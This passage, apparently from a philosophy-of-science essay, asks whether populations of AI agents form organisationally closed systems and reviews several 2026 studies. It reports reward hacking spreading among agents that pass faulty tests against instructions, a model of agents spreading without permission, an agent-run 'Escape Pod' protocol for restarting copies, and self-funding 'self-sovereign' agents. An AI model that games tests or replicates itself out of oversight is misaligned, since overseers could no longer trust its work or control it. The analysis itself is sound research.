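Each trustee is consistent, but the majority votes accept both reasons for the fence and reject the fence. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid such inconsistencies. To guarantee consistency, the trustees have to give up one of those conditions. They could vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, but the board would then build a fence that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have judgements of its own, which one can't infer from its members' judgements on the same question.

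If List and Pettit are right, closure is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. The board has a procedure for forming judgements but is not closed, since the trustees would survive without it and a government might pay for its office and choose its members. A bromeliad pool may be closed without having any such procedure.

Barandiaran and colleagues might not accept the board as an agent, because they require an agent to define its own identity, and the board's depends on laws and on people who recognise it. But their definition isn't limited to living things, and they allow that social processes might form a self-maintaining network. The two accounts may describe different kinds of agency. A bacterium doesn't need beliefs to be an agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, and a board could act rationally in voting to dissolve itself.

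### The argument in steps

The case against inferring agency from closure comes down to six steps:

1. A collective is a minimal agent only if it is an individual, adjusts its own exchange with its surroundings and does so by a standard of its own.
2. A set of constraints is closed if every member is both enabling and dependent.
3. A set can meet that definition even if nothing in it adjusts the exchange between the whole and its surroundings.
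4. So closure alone doesn't make a collective a minimal agent.
5. In a typical ecosystem, organisms adjust their own exchanges, and nothing adjusts the exchange of the whole.
6. So a typical ecosystem isn't a minimal agent, even if it is closed.

List and Pettit would reject premise 1 as an account of all agency. Corti can accept the argument but denies that closure provides the standard premise 1 requires.

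Anyone who wants to use Sfara and El-Hani's examples to show that ecosystems are agents has to reject premise 5, which would take a case where the regulation extends beyond the ecosystem's members to its surroundings. Defenders of Gaia can accept premise 5 for forests and lakes but deny it for the biosphere. They would have to reject premise 3 only if they thought that self-production guarantees such regulation, which the chemical network doesn't establish.

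Premise 2 is a definition, so someone could change it to make regulation part of closure. Closure might then come much closer to agency, but far fewer ecosystems would count as closed.

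## How could one test a population of AI agents for closure?

A population of AI agents might be closed without itself being an agent, so closure has to be tested separately from agency. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) holds that closure doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so a synthetic, nonliving system could have it. It adds that today's machines still get most of their repairs and goals from outside.

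To apply the ecosystem account to software, an investigator must decide what corresponds to carbon and what corresponds to the plants and decomposers that channel it.

### Flows and constraints

The flows of computation, data, money and human attention are worth tracking in a population of AI agents. Human attention matters because agents often need a person to approve a payment or answer a question, and people can handle only so many requests.

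| Flow | Candidate constraint | How it channels the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | An agent with the stable role of assigning jobs | Determines which jobs run, and when |
| Data | A shared store of records | Determines what other agents can look up |
| Money | An access rule for a bank account | Determines which purchases go through |
| Human attention | A tool that sorts requests for approval | Determines which requests a person sees first |

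A constraint has to stay intact while it shapes a process. Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, are a clear case, because they shape every output and normally don't change while the model runs. The text an agent is working on changes with every step, so it is part of the process rather than a constraint on it. An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions halfway through a task is a doubtful case, because its permissions may still constrain the task but its instructions don't.

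A single run of an agent may last only minutes, but its role (the instructions, permissions and tools each new run starts with) lasts across runs. The investigator should therefore usually list roles rather than runs, much as an ecologist might list decomposers as a group because the group outlasts any one fungus.

The test needs two time scales, one short enough for the roles to stay fixed while the agents work, and one long enough for the roles to break down and for something to renew them. If a task takes ten minutes and the agent's access keys expire every 90 days, a week-long test will probably miss the renewal of the keys.

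### Upkeep and input

For this test, one item depends on another if the other helps keep it in existence or in working order. An agent depends in this sense on another agent that repairs its software, but not on one that only sends it a daily sales report to process. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, traces the idea that parts must do more than interact to Kant, for whom the parts of an organism produce and shape one another.

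The distinction between upkeep and input matters less in an ecosystem, because an animal without food dies. Bich points out in *Biological Organization* that organisms can hardly ever shut down their own processes, whereas most artefacts can persist for a very long time without doing anything. An idle AI agent is like an artefact in this respect, since it could wait a year for the next sales report without deteriorating.

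One can test whether a supplier maintains a recipient or only provides its input by stopping the supplier for a while and giving the recipient its usual input from another source. If the recipient works normally, the supplier provided only input. If it fails until somebody repairs it, the supplier was maintaining it.

Software files barely wear out, but an agent can stop working when something it depends on changes, such as when a website moves its payment button, an access key expires, or another program switches to a different data format. Paid computation is the closest equivalent to food, since an agent stops running when nobody pays for it, and the provider may eventually delete the agent's files.

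### Finding the largest closed set

Once the investigator has listed the items and their dependences, a simple procedure finds the largest closed set.

1. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever X helps to maintain Y. Ignore any arrow from an item to itself.
2. Delete every item that depends on nothing else still in the list.
3. Delete every item on which nothing else still in the list depends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to delete.

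Every item that survives has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out, so the survivors meet the definition of closure. Each member of a closed set has both arrows within that set, so none can be the first deleted, and the procedure keeps them all. The survivors therefore include every closed set in the list, and the order of deletion doesn't affect the result. If nothing survives, the list contains no closed set.

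In *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, Brown and Vittadello (2025) use graphs in which an arrow means that one process enables another. They prove that every process in a closed graph lies either on a ring of arrows or on a path from one ring to another.

Several loops can therefore survive together, even if nothing connects them. To separate them, the investigator can group the items that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. An item on a path between two loops falls outside both groups, because it depends on one loop and supports the other but doesn't depend on the loop it supports.

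### An invented population

In an invented example, four kinds of AI agents run on the same model weights in a rented part of a data centre that has many other customers.

| Item | What it helps to maintain | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-writing agents | Testing and earning agents, by repairing their software | Testing agents, earning agents, weights, data centre |
| Testing agents | Tool-writing agents, by blocking faulty updates to their software | Tool-writing agents, earning agents, weights, data centre |
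| Record-keeping agents | Earning agents, by renewing their access keys | Earning agents, weights, data centre |
| Earning agents | The other three kinds of agents, by paying for their computation | Tool-writing agents, record-keeping agents, weights, data centre |
| Model weights | All four kinds of agents, which run on them | Data centre, for storage |
| Data centre | All four kinds of agents, and the weights | Nothing in the list |

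The first round removes the data centre because it depends on nothing in the list. The weights depend only on the data centre, so the next round removes them. Each of the four kinds of agents still depends on something that remains and maintains something that remains, so these four form the largest closed set. The weights and the data centre are boundary conditions, even though the agents would stop at once without them.

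All four kinds of agents also depend on one another, directly or indirectly. But they fail Montévil and Mossio's test for strict closure because they split into two closed pairs, tool writers with testers and record keepers with earners.

Suppose someone removes the earning agents. The record keepers maintained only the earners, so they now maintain nothing and drop out. The data centre and the weights drop out as before. The tool writers and testers remain and still maintain each other.

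But this smaller set can last only if someone else pays. The procedure shows which items maintain one another, assuming the boundary conditions hold, and removing the earners makes payment one of those conditions. If a company covers the bill, the tool writers and testers continue as a closed pair; otherwise all the agents stop.

The result would change in the other direction if the population were the data centre's only customer. The data centre would then depend on the earners' payments and stay in the list. The weights would also stay, because they depend on the data centre and the agents need them. All six items would then be closed, even though the agents and their software had not changed.

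### Removing one item at a time

Each arrow in such a list is a claim that an experiment could refute. The simplest experiment is to stop one kind of agent and see whether the agents that supposedly depend on it break down.

| Claimed upkeep | What to stop | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool writers maintain testers | Tool writing | The test software fails when outside programs change |
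| Tool writers maintain earners | Tool writing | The earners can no longer use their customers' systems |
| Testers maintain tool writers | Testing | Faulty updates build up until the tool writers can't work |
| Record keepers maintain earners | Record keeping | The earners' access keys expire and they can't take payments |
| Earners maintain the other agents | Earning | The data centre stops running the others |

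To test one dependency at a time, the experimenters must themselves keep the other agents working. Otherwise, stopping the testers might disable the tool writers, whose failure would then disable the earners, and the testers would appear to maintain the earners directly.

The last row of the table combines three claims, so there are seven arrows among the agents. An experimenter with limited time should begin with the three that would change which agents belong to the closed set if any one of them were wrong. If testers don't maintain tool writers, the testers drop out of the set. If either of the two arrows between record keepers and earners is wrong, the record keepers drop out. Any one of the other four arrows could be wrong without changing which agents belong to the set.

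López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that an intervention can do more damage than intended. For example, cutting power to the tool writers' server might also disable a database that the testers use. If the testers then failed, their failure would not be evidence that the tool writers maintain them. A fair comparison would be another shutdown that disrupts the population about as much but does not affect tool writing.

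Reserves can also hide a dependence. Brown and Vittadello note that in a network of chemical reactions, one reaction may stop depending on another once the system has stockpiled the other's product. If the agents in the invented population have $9,000 in the bank and spend $300 a day, stopping the earners for a week won't reveal that the other agents depend on them. The experiment would have to last more than 30 days, or the experimenters would have to freeze the reserve.

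López-Díaz and Gershenson also recommend testing for regeneration by disabling a constraint and seeing whether the rest of the system restores or replaces it. For example, if someone corrupts the testers' software, the tool writers should be able to repair it. If an engineer has to step in each time, the claim of closure is weaker, even if the agents work well together between repairs.

### Who draws the list?

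In 2020 the philosophers Cusimano and Sterner argued that closure isn't an objective feature of a system, because investigators can redescribe the system with a different number of constraints in different relations. They said that even a candle flame can be closed on a more thorough analysis. Someone might, for instance, list the melted wax, the hot zone and the draught of air as separate constraints, and argue that each helps to maintain the others.

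This result is awkward for the account's proponents, who deny that a flame is closed. *A Tale of Two Principles* points out that these proponents had criticized Varela's and Rosen's older accounts for not clearly separating life from candle flames and the water cycle.

Merging items can create closure. Suppose tool writers maintain testers and testers maintain earners, but earners maintain nothing. No part of this chain is closed. If the investigator lists the tool writers and earners together as "the operations team", the team and the testers maintain each other, so together they are closed. Brown and Vittadello describe a chemical example in which three reactions form a cycle only if one treats two of them as a single process.

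The investigator could prevent this by treating two items as one only if the part that receives the upkeep also helps to maintain the part that provides it. Here the earners would have to help to maintain the tool writers, and if they did, there would already be a real loop.

Splitting items can make closure disappear. In the invented population, the earners' money passes through the data centre's billing system, which releases computation to the agents. If the investigator lists the billing system as a separate item, the arrows from the earners to the other agents disappear, because those agents now depend directly on the billing system. The billing system has many other customers and doesn't depend on the earners, so the earners drop out. The record keepers drop out next, leaving only the tool writers and testers.

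The investigator could instead list the population's data-centre account in place of the billing system. The account stays open only while the earners pay, and the agents run only while it is open. The closed set then has five members: the account and all four kinds of agents.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the account is the better item to list because it is what changes when the payments stop, which an experiment could show. Cusimano and Sterner are right that the result depends on the description, but that doesn't make all descriptions equally good.

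Brown and Vittadello even treat the dependence on perspective as an advantage. They define ways of mapping a detailed graph onto a coarser one so that every loop in the detailed graph corresponds to a loop in the coarser one. They also distinguish cases where the coarser graph has a loop that the detailed one lacks, as with the operations team. Comparing descriptions this way shows exactly where two investigators disagree, but not which of them is right. Brown and Vittadello leave that to empirical study.

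Their graphs also replace constraints with processes, which avoids the problem that a constraint on one time scale is a process on another. The disadvantage is that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all count as closed. So might two agents that keep answering each other's messages, if each reply is necessary for the next. Process graphs are therefore useful for finding loops among AI agents, but the investigator still has to check whether the items in a loop are constraints that stay intact while they work.

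### Faults that keep themselves going

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organisational account counts too many things as having functions. One example, from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, is a laboratory hose that leaks a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that isn't its function.

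The organisational account can exclude the hose by requiring several parts that contribute in different ways. Garson replies that panic disorder meets this requirement. People who have had a panic attack may become alert to odd bodily sensations, mistake one for a sign of a heart attack, and panic again. They may also avoid whatever set off the attack, and so never learn that it was harmless. The alertness, the false beliefs and the attacks sustain one another, yet clinicians almost always describe the disorder as a dysfunction.

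Software could similarly contain two bugs, each of which crashes the program that would have detected the other. Each bug channels computation, stays unchanged while doing so, and persists only because of the other. They would pass the pruning procedure as a closed pair, even though engineers would consider both to be faults.

Proponents could reply that the body, not the panic attack, builds and repairs the nerve cells behind the attack. By Montévil and Mossio's rule, only the body as a whole is closed. Garson considers a related reply, that only parts that help the organism survive or reproduce have functions, but objects that the account would then no longer be general enough to cover ecosystems.

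This problem is more acute for AI agents, because they don't build their own hardware either. If closure requires the members to produce one another's physical parts, neither panic disorder nor any population of agents on rented machines qualifies. If the members only have to keep one another in working order, both such a population and the two bugs could be closed.

The best response is to accept the bugs as a case of closure and follow Rider in treating closure as a theoretical model, judged by its usefulness. The model correctly predicts that fixing either bug will expose the other. For a population of agents, it could predict which roles will fail together if someone shuts one of them down. But anyone who adopts this reading can't then argue that because the agents are closed, they must have functions in the sense that hearts do.

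Garson accepts that the parts of a tumour have functions, even though the tumour harms the patient, because cancer cells undergo selection and can adapt to resist treatment. For the same reason, a population of AI agents might have functions, whether or not it was closed, if its agents made varied copies of themselves and some kinds of copies lasted longer than others.

### Does software make the problem worse?

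The parts of an organism have physical edges that limit how an investigator can reasonably divide it. But a programmer can merge two AI agents into one by editing a configuration file, or split one agent's work among five. The number of agents an investigator counts may therefore reflect a decision somebody made for convenience.

Backups also make the test harder to interpret. Engineers usually keep them, so an agent that disappears may soon be running again even if no other agent did anything to restore it. This is upkeep within the population if the record-keeping agents make and restore the backups, but outside maintenance if the company that runs the population does. The two cases could look identical to someone who only watched whether the agents came back.

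Agents that run on the same weights can also appear to depend on one another when they don't. If the developer replaces the weights with a faulty version, the testers and the tool writers may fail within minutes of each other, but only because they share a boundary condition.

A population of AI agents is much easier to experiment on than a forest. An experimenter could make 20 copies of a population, stop the testers in 10 of them and compare the results. Logs could record which agent repaired which tool, and when. If an experiment destroyed a population, the experimenter could start again from a saved copy.

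Copying works less well for dependences that involve money or people. Twenty copies of the earning agents can't all serve the same customers or draw on the same bank account, so the experimenter would need simulated customers. The test would then show whether the earners could support the population in the simulation, which might be far easier than supporting it with money from real customers.

### Reporting the result

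López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend stating in advance what a claim of closure is about, including the proposed boundary and the period it covers, so that the claim can be refuted. This would stop an investigator from inventing the operations team after finding no loop in the original list. They also recommend recording outside supplies explicitly, so the weights and the data centre belong in the graph even though they will drop out. After the removal and regeneration experiments, the investigator should repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, time scales and ways of dividing the system.

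López-Díaz and Gershenson propose to report the outcome as a profile instead of a yes or no. Each of the n constraints gets a score between 0 and 1, which gives

CEP = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where CEP stands for "closure evidence profile". A score is high if the evidence shows that the constraint makes a causal difference, that the system itself regenerates it, and that neither the experimenter nor the environment keeps supplying it.

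Suppose the tool writers, testers and record keepers in the invented population each score 0.9, but the earners score 0.1 because the company's staff rebuild them every week. If the earners depend on the staff and not on the other agents, they don't belong in the closed set, and without them the record keepers don't either. The evidence would then support a closed pair of tool writers and testers, with the company's weekly repairs to the earners helping to pay the pair's bills. The average score of 0.7 would still look like fairly good evidence for closure, even though two of the four roles would fall outside the closed set.

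The scores involve judgement, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as preliminary. A profile also still depends on how someone divides the system. But it shows readers the constraint on which a claim of closure is weakest, so they know what to test next.

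## Do any populations of AI agents keep one another going?

The tool writers, testers, record keepers and earners in the previous section were invented to form a closed set. In a real population, researchers have to find the dependences. No 2026 study of AI agents seems to have run the full testing procedure, but several took relevant measurements. These studies can be compared by what the agents maintain for one another, what comes from outside, and whether the dependence is specific and mutual. A dependence is specific if an agent needs a particular kind of partner rather than just any other agent.

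### A world with scarce food

The most detailed experiment took place in TerraLingua, a simulated world that researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built so that its agents could die. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid of 50 by 50 cells with 20 agents at the start of each run, all controlled by the same language model. An agent began with 50 units of energy, spent some at every step and gained more by moving onto food. It died when its energy ran out, or after 100 steps at the latest. An agent with enough energy could produce an offspring, which inherited its personality scores with small random changes. Neighbours could exchange messages, and could give each other energy or take it from each other.

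Agents in TerraLingua could also leave artefacts, short texts with a name and a place on the grid. Any agent that entered the cell could read the artefact, change it, take it or destroy it. The agent that wrote it decided how long it would last and could make it permanent, so an artefact could survive many generations of agents. Agents wrote lists of food locations, path markers and plans for dividing up the grid. Late in one run, some wrote orders to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for independence.

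A path marker is a plausible constraint, because it channels the agents' movements and stays the same when they read it. It is also dependent, at least in that an agent has to write it. Once written, an artefact with no time limit persists without upkeep, but agents may need to update it to keep it working. Food in TerraLingua decays and agents eat it, so agents who follow a list of food locations that nobody revises will soon find empty cells.

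It is less clear that the artefacts are enabling. One agent wrote an artefact titled "energy share hub", with instructions for activating it to transfer 10 units of energy. The hub couldn't transfer energy, because artefacts in TerraLingua are only text and don't alter the physical world. At most, it could have reminded agents that they could give energy away.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. In the INERT version, agents could write artefacts but couldn't perceive them, which makes it close to a removal experiment. The table compares INERT with the standard version, CORE, and the four others for which the paper gives both averages.

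| Version | What was different | Steps the population lasted | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | Standard version: scarce food, readable artefacts | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| INERT | No agent could perceive existing artefacts | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |
| NO MOTIVATION | Instructions gave only the physical rules | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| LONG MEMORY | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | 755.2 | 2.84 |
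| ABUNDANCE | Plentiful food, plus the longer memory | 418.6 | 3.70 |
| CREATIVE | Instructions encouraged creativity | 107.8 | 9.62 |

Populations lasted about 35% longer when no agent could read the artefacts, so the artefacts, taken together, weren't necessary for survival. But each version had only five runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

The comparison also doesn't show that the artefacts were useless. Hiding them removed whatever help they gave, but it also shortened the text the model had to process at each step, and the researchers think this explains the longer runs. The result for LONG MEMORY fits that explanation, since agents with more to read died out sooner. A fairer test would replace each artefact with meaningless text of the same length. If populations then died out sooner than in CORE, that would show the artefacts had been helping.

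The artefacts did affect how the agents lived together, though this doesn't show that they kept any agents alive. When a second language model labelled the logs, INERT had less altruism and more aggression than any other version. Its agents also split into more communities, 16.6 on average. In general, about 41% of the agents in a community read a given artefact of that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it.

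The artefacts also didn't clearly maintain one another. Agents often built new artefacts out of old ones, and in CORE the longest line of descent averaged 175 artefacts. But descent only makes later artefacts depend on earlier ones, as a survival guide may need an earlier food list.

Two other dependences matter more for survival. One is on gifts of energy, which agents made in all eight versions and which could presumably save a starving neighbour. No version removed the ability to give, so nobody knows how much the gifts contributed.

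The other is reproduction. Since no agent lived longer than 100 steps, a population that lasted 1,671 steps must have included at least 17 successive lifetimes, and every agent after the first 20 needed a parent. Agents in the CREATIVE populations wrote a great deal but rarely foraged or reproduced, and without enough offspring these populations died out after about one lifetime. Offspring depend on a parent, but the parent doesn't depend on them. Also, if an investigator lists roles, as the testing procedure recommends, reproduction becomes an arrow from "agent" to itself, and the procedure ignores such arrows.

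The researchers supplied everything else: the food, the rules, the language model and the computers. Nothing an agent did could affect whether these continued. Within those limits the agents kept their population going for a long time, but the experiment doesn't show that different kinds of agents, or agents and artefacts, needed each other to do so.

### Keeping up numbers without roles

A population can therefore maintain itself in one sense, by replacing its members, without being closed. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) offer a model of how this might depend on population size. They are concerned with agents that might spread without permission, and they present the model as a toy theory, not a forecast.

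Let N be the number of agents. During each period of length τ, the agents make one joint attempt to add new members, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out whatever happens. The population then changes according to

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

It grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is smaller. If the agents worked separately, each would have a fixed chance of success, and the size of the population would make no difference to whether it grew. Crawley and Tanaka assume instead that cooperation makes larger groups more likely to succeed:

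p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the chance of success for a group of known size N_ref, and β measures how much a group gains from being larger. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the size at which additions just balance losses:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

Suppose a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to maintain its size, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A population of 400 would shrink and one of 500 would grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both.

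In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Some species need so much company that a small population declines while a large one grows, a pattern called a strong Allee effect.

In a population near such a threshold, the agents depend on one another, because if enough of them were removed, the rest would die out. Each agent needs the population to be large enough, but it doesn't need any other particular agent. The equation also doesn't represent roles. Crawley and Tanaka allow agents to differ, but they hold the mix of kinds fixed as the population grows and represent it by an average. In an ecosystem of plants and decomposers, by contrast, each group does something that the other can't do for itself, and doubling the plants wouldn't make up for losing the decomposers.

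Growth is poor evidence of closure, because a population of identical agents could multiply without any of the distinct roles that closure requires. A closed population could also shrink, as a forest does when the climate dries.

### Agents that might pay their own way

The agents in TerraLingua could starve, but they never had to pay for the computers they ran on. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents bear that cost. They set up six agents, running on models from several companies, with internet access, long-term memory and some means of taking payments. Each call to a model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The published account covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

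None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and when it became clear that they would spend it all, the researchers added an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of 20 essays that an agent named sami had written and published. This was the only income any agent earned on its own, about 1% of a month's allowance.

The clearest loop in OpenLife is inside each agent. The language model keeps no memory between sessions, so each time it wakes it reads files that earlier sessions wrote, including a description of who the agent is and how it should act. It can then rewrite those files for the next session. This resembles mutual upkeep between files and sessions, but it would work the same way without the other five agents.

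Some arrangements did connect the agents. One agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and warned the others, which may have saved them money. The agents also set up a "Web of Trust", in which they sign records of one another's memory to confirm that each has been running continuously. The signatures are mutual and fairly specific, because they must come from established members. But Masumori and colleagues don't report that any agent stopped working for lack of signatures, so it is unclear whether the signatures maintain anything except a reputation.

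A third arrangement, which the agents called the Escape Pod protocol, would be upkeep in the full sense if it worked, because the group would be regenerating a lost member. A stored copy of an agent can start on another computer only after the group agrees that the computer hosting the agent has died. Masumori and colleagues describe the protocol but report no case in which it restored an agent.

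People did most of the maintenance, including creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents asked for. Early in the project, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to the code under human supervision. In OpenLife, it is the closest equivalent to the tool writers of the invented population. The other agents presumably needed some of its work, but nothing suggests that kei needed them.

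OpenLife is therefore much like an orchard that would die out without its growers, and Masumori and colleagues don't claim that it is closed. It could still be part of a closed set, but that set would probably have to include the people, and they would have to depend on the agents in return.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss what an agent would need to do without such help. They built nothing. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources for its own operation without continuing human involvement, and they distinguish four levels:

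1. a tool that runs at a sponsor's expense;
2. an agent that covers its own costs;
3. an agent that also survives the loss of any one copy, because others replace it;
4. an agent that also adapts its methods as conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue E[R] over some period is at least as large as its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op.

The cost includes calls to the model, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. The six OpenLife agents were far below this level. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet, but consider them possible in the near term.

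An agent that met this condition would be supporting itself, which is different from belonging to a group whose members support one another. If ten agents each covered their own costs, any one of them could shut down and the other nine would keep running. Any closed loop would involve only one agent, such as the loop between an agent and the account it keeps open by paying.

Agents could keep one another going by pooling their money. Qu and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which all the copies of an agent pay their earnings into a shared wallet and draw on it. A copy that had a bad month could then survive on what the others earned, but if enough copies stopped earning, all of them would stop running. The copies would support one another while all doing the same work, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Their support would become specific if some copies earned the money and others did repairs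 that the earners couldn't do for themselves.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can change one another's behaviour a great deal without keeping one another going. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test.

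In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop the spread. An AI reviewer that checked the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

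Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one agent was told to cheat in every round, and every agent could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The influence doesn't extend to every model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that Vaid tested in teams, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The effect on the other models was often large. Because agents saw different records at random, this effect is much better evidence that one agent affects another than a correlation would be.

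But this influence is not evidence that the agents keep one another going. Agents didn't run better or longer when their neighbours cheated, or break down when their neighbours were honest. Neighbours in a network can copy each other, so a map of who influenced whom would contain many loops, but none of them would consist of agents maintaining one another.

Vaid found only limited support for the idea that the cheating maintained itself, with the agents as its hosts. The planted agent cheated in every round, so the networks don't show whether cheating would have lasted without a steady outside source. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when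 a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, so most of the effect did not outlast the conversation.

### Two million registered agents

Laboratory networks are small and short-lived, so agents in an open network might support one another in ways that don't appear in the laboratory. The largest open network that researchers have studied is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), it had more than two million registered agents in early 2026.

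Most of the agents didn't stay active for long. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days after 27 January. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped doing either more than two days before the period ended. Two days is a short gap, so some of these agents may have come back. Still, the network seems to have stayed busy largely because people kept adding new agents. Similarly, some predators are present in a place every year only because more of them keep arriving from elsewhere.

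The active agents mostly didn't answer one another. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented on their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. This may conflict less than it seems to with the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, since rewards could be powerful and still be rare. In any case, a reward of this kind is influence. A comment, like the sales report in the previous section, gives another agent something to respond to, and an agent that receives none remains in working order.

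The agents kept posting largely because of outside influences. The platform published a checklist for agents to download and carry out every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of the platform's instructions and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one. When the platform introduced new limits for newcomers, the average number of actions an agent took on its first day fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Around 1 March, the platform redesigned the checklist to tell agents not to post just because they hadn't posted for a while, and daily posts dropped by 48%.

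These comparisons are the closest anyone has come to a removal test on Moltbook, although an outside condition changed, not another agent. The 48% figure calls for some caution because it rests on four days of data after the change. Posting had also more than doubled after a different change in late February, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

The agents' owners supply the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which people specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and what it carries over from one session to the next. The longest study of Moltbook, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that owners keep contributing after they have written these files. It analysed 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents between January and June.

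Lai and colleagues measured how much an agent's posts differed in meaning. On their scale, identical texts score 0, and two unrelated posts by different users of Reddit, a human discussion site, score about 0.89. The posts a typical Moltbook agent made within a week scored 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. The agents' scores also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores didn't decline. So the range of what a typical agent posted was slowly narrowing, even with people configuring and steering the agents.

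About one agent in eight stayed both varied and distinctive. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. The owners of more varied agents tended to care more about originality, supply broader material and revise it when the agent began to repeat itself. In the survey, 39% of these owners had last changed the agent's model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the owners of less varied agents. The samples are small, and owners who value originality may differ from other owners in many ways.

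The study also hints that some agents support others. In communities with more of the original agents, the other agents' posts were more varied too. If the original agents caused this, they were supplying something that the others were short of. But original agents may gather where the conversation is already good, and nobody has removed them to see whether the others' posts become less varied. Even if they did, the other agents would still be able to run.

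### The cases compared

None of these populations comes out as closed, though for different reasons.

| Case | What do the agents maintain for one another? | What comes from outside? | Is the dependence specific and mutual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraLingua | Parents produce offspring; agents share energy and revise artefacts | Food, rules, model, computers | Not shown; populations lasted longer when agents couldn't read artefacts |
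| Crawley and Tanaka's model (theory only) | The size of the population | Operating conditions, which the model holds constant | Mutual but not specific |
| OpenLife | Warnings and signatures; in principle, recovery after a failure | Allowance, accounts, repairs, models | The signatures are, but no agent is known to have needed them to keep running |
| Self-sovereign agents (argued, not built) | Nothing, unless they share money | Customers, computing services, models | With shared money, mutual but not specific |
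| Vaid's networks | Nothing; they pass on cheating | Tasks, models, a planted cheater | No |
| Moltbook | Nothing shown; they give one another material to respond to | Owners, the platform and its checklist, models | No; few interactions are even reciprocal |

Several of the "not shown" entries could change, because the researchers haven't removed the things that matter most:

- In TerraLingua, nobody has disabled gifts of energy, or hidden only the food lists while leaving the other artefacts readable.
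- In OpenLife, nobody has reported stopping kei, withholding the signatures or shutting down one of the six agents to see whether the others suffer. The researchers also haven't stopped making repairs to see which ones the agents could take over.
- On Moltbook, nobody has removed the agents that others respond to most. Tens of thousands of agents have left of their own accord or because their owners stopped them, so one could check whether their regular partners then left sooner than similar agents did. But a change to the platform could have driven both away.

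The energy gifts would be the easiest to test. TerraLingua's code is public, and the experiment would only require deleting one action from the list agents choose from. If populations then died out much sooner, the gifts would count as upkeep. Showing that they were also specific would require a further test, such as blocking gifts between agents that had taken on different roles while allowing them between agents in the same role.

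## What would follow if a population of AI agents were closed but not an agent?

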